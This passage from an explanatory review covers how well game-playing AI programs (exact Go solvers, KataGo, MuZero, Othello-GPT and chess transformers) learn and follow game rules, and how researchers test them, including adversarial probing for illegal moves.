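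The Go puzzles also leave out the conditions behind KataGo's worst known failures. The solver needs walls it can prove safe, while the cyclic-group attack targets a large group that can be captured. The pass attack depends on wide areas KataGo hasn't secured. A perfect score on the puzzles would therefore provide almost no evidence about either weakness.

A program's measured accuracy can depend on which positions are tested. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players remove squares from a grid and try not to take the poisoned corner. On a 10-by-11 Chomp board, the standard program matched an exact solver on 47% of the moves they checked. After they added the solver's answers to its training, it matched the solver on every checked move in 60 complete games, but on only 29 of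 35 positions reached by random moves.

In Connect Four, the same addition raised agreement with the solver in complete games from 79% to 85%, but neither program played a perfect game. The solver gives faster wins higher scores, so some disagreements may have been moves that still won, but more slowly. Kong and colleagues caution against generalising from two small games and their own training runs.

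Exact solvers can now handle some Go positions without cleanly separated regions. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih and colleagues (2025) report that a solver answered 83 of 106 problems from a book by the professional Cho Chikun, within five minutes each. The researchers examined seven problems closely and found answers to two that differed from the book's. One answer saved the stones but left less territory, so it was rejected in the book. The other was a valid solution overlooked in the book. The solver's network misjudged the first two moves of the solutions to that problem, but the search still found the proof.

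Whole boards can still be solved only when they are tiny. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) gives exact values for boards of up to 30 points, except some that are one row high. These values can depend on the repetition rule. On a 4-by-7 board, Black wins all 28 points under a basic ko rule, but wins by only 12 if no earlier board position may recur.

Without a safeguard, their solver would also make a mistake similar to the early pass. In a 3-by-3 example, Benson's method gives Black all nine points, although white stones are still on the board. But Black has just passed, so White can end the game by passing too. Every stone then counts as alive, the score is 3–3, and White wins with the 4.5-point komi. The solver therefore doesn't use this kind of proof for a player who has just passed.

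## Rule knowledge in programs that are not given the rules

Exact solvers have found small misjudgements in KataGo's endgame play, but KataGo never makes an illegal move or miscounts a finished game, because code handles both. Some other programs have to learn legality and scoring from examples. Researchers have tested how well these programs do so in several board games, including in positions unlike the examples.

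### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, plays Go, chess and shogi without using the rules to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, list three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search: working out the position after a move, excluding illegal moves, and recognising the end of the game. MuZero's search uses a neural network for all three.

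The network has three parts. In Go, the first converts the last eight board positions into a "hidden state", a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces a new hidden state. The third turns any hidden state into move probabilities and a value estimate. To look five moves ahead, the search applies the second part five times without ever producing a board.

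The training does not require a hidden state to resemble a board. The training program takes a position from a self-play game and feeds in the next five moves played. It then adjusts the network so that, at each step, the probabilities match the search's choices in the real game and the value matches the final result. A hidden state can leave out any part of the position that does not affect these predictions.

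This was enough for very strong play. In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero while using a smaller network for each position. It also kept getting stronger as its time per move increased to ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as it had in training.

MuZero still gets some help from the rules. Ordinary code runs the actual games and records who won. It also supplies the legal moves in the current position, so the search never starts with an illegal one. Deeper in the search tree, nothing excludes illegal moves, but the network gives them low probabilities because they never occur in its training games.

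### A search that continues after the game has ended

When KataGo's search reaches the end of a game, it stops and takes the result from the scoring code. MuZero's search always uses the network's estimate and can continue past the end of the game. To make this harmless, Schrittwieser and colleagues train the network as if a finished game stays the same whatever move follows, so it learns to keep predicting the same result.

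MuZero therefore lacks KataGo's safeguard against an early pass. If its network gave a 99% chance of winning after two passes, every visit would add another 0.99 from the same network to the average for the pass, so more search would not correct a wrong estimate.

MuZero also has to learn what a pass does. Its network receives a Go move as a grid of zeros with a 1 at the point played, and a pass as a grid of all zeros. It must learn from its games that one blank grid gives the turn to the opponent and that two in a row end the game. It can probably learn this well for ordinary endings, where few dead stones affect the count. Nobody seems to have tried the pass attack on MuZero, so its weakness to early passes is a prediction based on its design.

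### How accurate the model is in unfamiliar positions

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what the hidden states contain. They trained small MuZero programs on 9-by-9 Go and on Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the board from a hidden state.

The decoder put the stones in the right places for positions from the programs' latest games, but it added blurred, nonexistent stones to positions from their earliest games, which the finished programs no longer reached. The reconstructions also became blurred when the network predicted 20 moves ahead. The decoder may have caused some of the blur, since it was also reconstructing unfamiliar positions. But MuZero's predictions of moves and values, which don't depend on the decoder, were also generally less accurate in the early positions.

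The Gomoku search trees included impossible positions, such as one with a stone placed on an occupied point. In another line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value estimate still favoured Black. On average, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. This is good evidence that the treatment of finished games works in Gomoku, where the winning row is visible on the board. In Go, the result depends on two passes and a count of the whole board, so the Gomoku test doesn't show what happens after a double pass.

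MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search averages many estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so their average was more accurate than a single estimate. Averaging wouldn't help with an error like KataGo's early pass, because the network overestimates its chances in nearly every position it examines.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied two simple control tasks and a video game. It found that the learned model became less accurate as actions differed more from the program's usual behaviour. The search still worked because the program's own move probabilities kept it mostly close to that behaviour. In a two-player game, an opponent can lead the game into positions that the program's usual play would rarely reach.

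### Learning Othello from lists of moves

MuZero receives the current board, but the network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained in *Emergent World Representations* receives only a list of the moves so far. They used Othello, which is played on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell whether a move is legal, a player must know the current colour of discs that may have changed several times.

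Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts the next move in a game of Othello. Its input represents each square as an arbitrary symbol and does not indicate which squares are neighbours or that discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. In games not used for training, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

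Memorised games can't explain this result. Othello has four possible opening moves. Li and colleagues chose one and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then tested whether the network represented the board internally by training probes, small separate classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games. Probes of an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of the time.

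A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether altering the activations changed the network's predicted moves. They chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, then checked the network's most probable moves against the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. In positions that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

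This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT's moves depend on an internal board, and that it can apply the rules to boards it has never encountered. Later studies have supported the finding. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a simpler, linear probe can recover the board and which discs a move has just flipped. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board layouts in seven language models trained on Othello moves. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) reports a comparable result in Go, where a language model predicted the board after a move almost without error. That task requires knowing the capture rule but not how to count the final score.

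The 0.01% error rate covers only the move the network rates most probable. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves in *From States to Dynamics*. The total rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. One difficulty is that the move list doesn't mark when a player with no legal move misses a turn, so the network has to work out from the position whose turn it is.

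### Different move lists that lead to the same position

Many positions allow the same next moves, so a program can often choose a legal move without tracking exactly where the pieces are. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore test longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above a threshold (1% for Othello).

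Their compression test uses two move lists that lead to the same position. A network that tracks the position should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one list, and the network fails if it rejects any of them after the other list. The score is the share of positions on which it passes.

The distinction test uses two lists that lead to different positions. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the legal continuations from the two positions, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the continuations that the network accepts. The true boundary *B* contains every continuation that is legal from the first position but becomes illegal from the second at its last move. The network's own boundary *B*′ has the same definition, with accepted continuations in place of legal ones. The two scores are:

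- recall = the share of *B* that is in *M*₁ but not in *M*₂
- precision = the share of *B*′ that is in *L*₁ but not in *L*₂

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four in which players ignore rows of four and drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so any column with space is a legal move. Suppose the board has six rows. In one position, column 1 holds two discs and column 2 holds four. In the other, column 1 holds four and column 2 holds two. All seven columns are open in both, so a test of the next move can't distinguish the positions. But three more discs fit into column 1 only in the first position, so the continuation 1-1-1 belongs to the boundary.

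A program that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one in seven would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions on a board with 1,000 rows. But it would accept 1-1-1 in both example positions, and its recall would be zero for every pair of different positions. It would get a perfect compression score because it treats all move lists alike, so researchers need to use the two tests together.

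Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Othello-GPT. They also let it play out games while replacing some of its moves with random legal ones, and counted the games in which all of its own moves were legal.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no moves replaced | Legal games, 1% replaced | Legal games, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
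| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The championship network played legally when it chose every move itself, but a few unusual moves were enough to make it play illegally. Such moves had little effect on the network trained on random games.

The championship network's compression score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. A move with a probability of 1.1% after one list and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure, and each position gives the network many chances to fail. The replaced-move test avoids this objection because it counts only illegal moves. A preference for strong moves doesn't explain the compression failures, since the best move in Othello depends on the position and not on how the players reached it.

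Random games may have worked better because they include many positions that experts would never reach, but the network trained on them also had about 180 times as many games to learn from.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up led by Vafa, suggests that a network may recover enough of a position to play legally without recovering all of it. The researchers took an Othello network trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal next moves as the real position.

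### Chess networks under attack

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) carried out a harsher test in chess. They trained 24 transformer networks on move lists, then played against them using a program to choose the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. Like the adversary against KataGo, the program needed to read the network's outputs. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But none of the 24 was sound, since each chose an illegal move after at least one legal sequence.

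The most robust networks had trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The table shows how often the standard version made an illegal move at some point in a game:

| Opening | Against random moves | Against the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 11% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

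In chess, a standard network trained on ten million random games still made an illegal move in 97% of games against the attack. This casts some doubt on the near-perfect Othello results. The hardest opponent in Vafa and colleagues' test played the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, and Balogh and Jelasity found that in chess such an opponent was often no more effective than one that played random moves. Othello-GPT might do worse against an opponent that directly tries to cause illegal replies.

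Many of the chess networks also suddenly began to fail when games passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules for moving pieces don't change at that point, so these networks had evidently learned something that depended on the length of the move list.

Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to read the board from a network's activations. When they made the standard Lichess network choose an illegal move by trying to confuse the probe, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. In those cases, the network chose the move even though its activations contained the correct information. They conclude that the probe's board has little effect on the choice of move. This doesn't directly contradict the Othello result, because they studied a different game and read only the last layer, while Li and colleagues altered several layers.

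Other chess studies disagree about how well rule knowledge carries over to unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested for valid moves in four kinds of unfamiliar position and found evidence that a transformer can combine what it has learned in new ways. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that the general-purpose language models of the time made illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. It argues that illegal moves are better evidence of missing rule knowledge than weak play. People may also play worse in unfamiliar positions, but the procedure for checking whether a move is legal is always the same, so someone who knows the rules should only need more time.

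### Rules that the training games leave out

A network may fail to follow a rule because its games rarely involved it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this with the chess rule that a player whose king is in check must deal with the threat at once. They trained networks on games without any checks, then tested them on pairs of positions. Each pair used the same two moves, but the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The smallest network preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest in 78%. Fully trained networks did so in 93–97% of pairs, and a network that ignored the board would have scored zero. The networks trained without checks had therefore learned part of the rule.

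In related experiments, the networks still processed games with checks but were not trained on the replies. One network assigned about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check. Once the researchers restored that training, it learned to answer checks from only a small fraction of the examples a new network would have needed. In Othello, networks learned the rule about missing a turn within about eight training steps.

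Training the smallest chess network on one kind of check didn't prepare it for another. After 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked, its probability of a legal reply to such checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. KataGo's training on ring-shaped groups had a similar limit.

How often a rule matters also depends on who is playing. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a small board game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches a length limit. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players, so a check based on random games could easily miss an error in it. The count of stray stones in Go may instead matter more in random games, because programs that search seldom let it decide a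 game.

### Where the comparison with KataGo fails

The Othello and chess results show that a network can play legally in ordinary games without fully tracking the position. KataGo doesn't have this problem, because it receives the location of every stone on the board each turn. Two games that reach the same position give its network nearly the same input, so it would do well on a compression test whether or not it had learned the scoring rule.

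KataGo's early pass was a legal move, so a test that checked only for illegal moves would have found no errors by KataGo in any game it lost to the adversary. KataGo wrongly predicted what the pass would lead to. Othello-GPT doesn't have to make such predictions, because it learns to continue a list of moves, not to win. Othello-GPT and similar networks also play without search, so their failures are more like those of KataGo's policy network than those of the full program.

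MuZero is a better comparison because it learns through self-play, uses search and tries to win. Guei and colleagues have published the code and data for their 9-by-9 MuZero Go program, and the pass attack works against KataGo on boards of the same size. Researchers could give the MuZero program positions with stray stones, enter two passes, and compare its value estimate with the official result. A large error would be more serious than the same error in KataGo's network, because a short search can correct KataGo's error.
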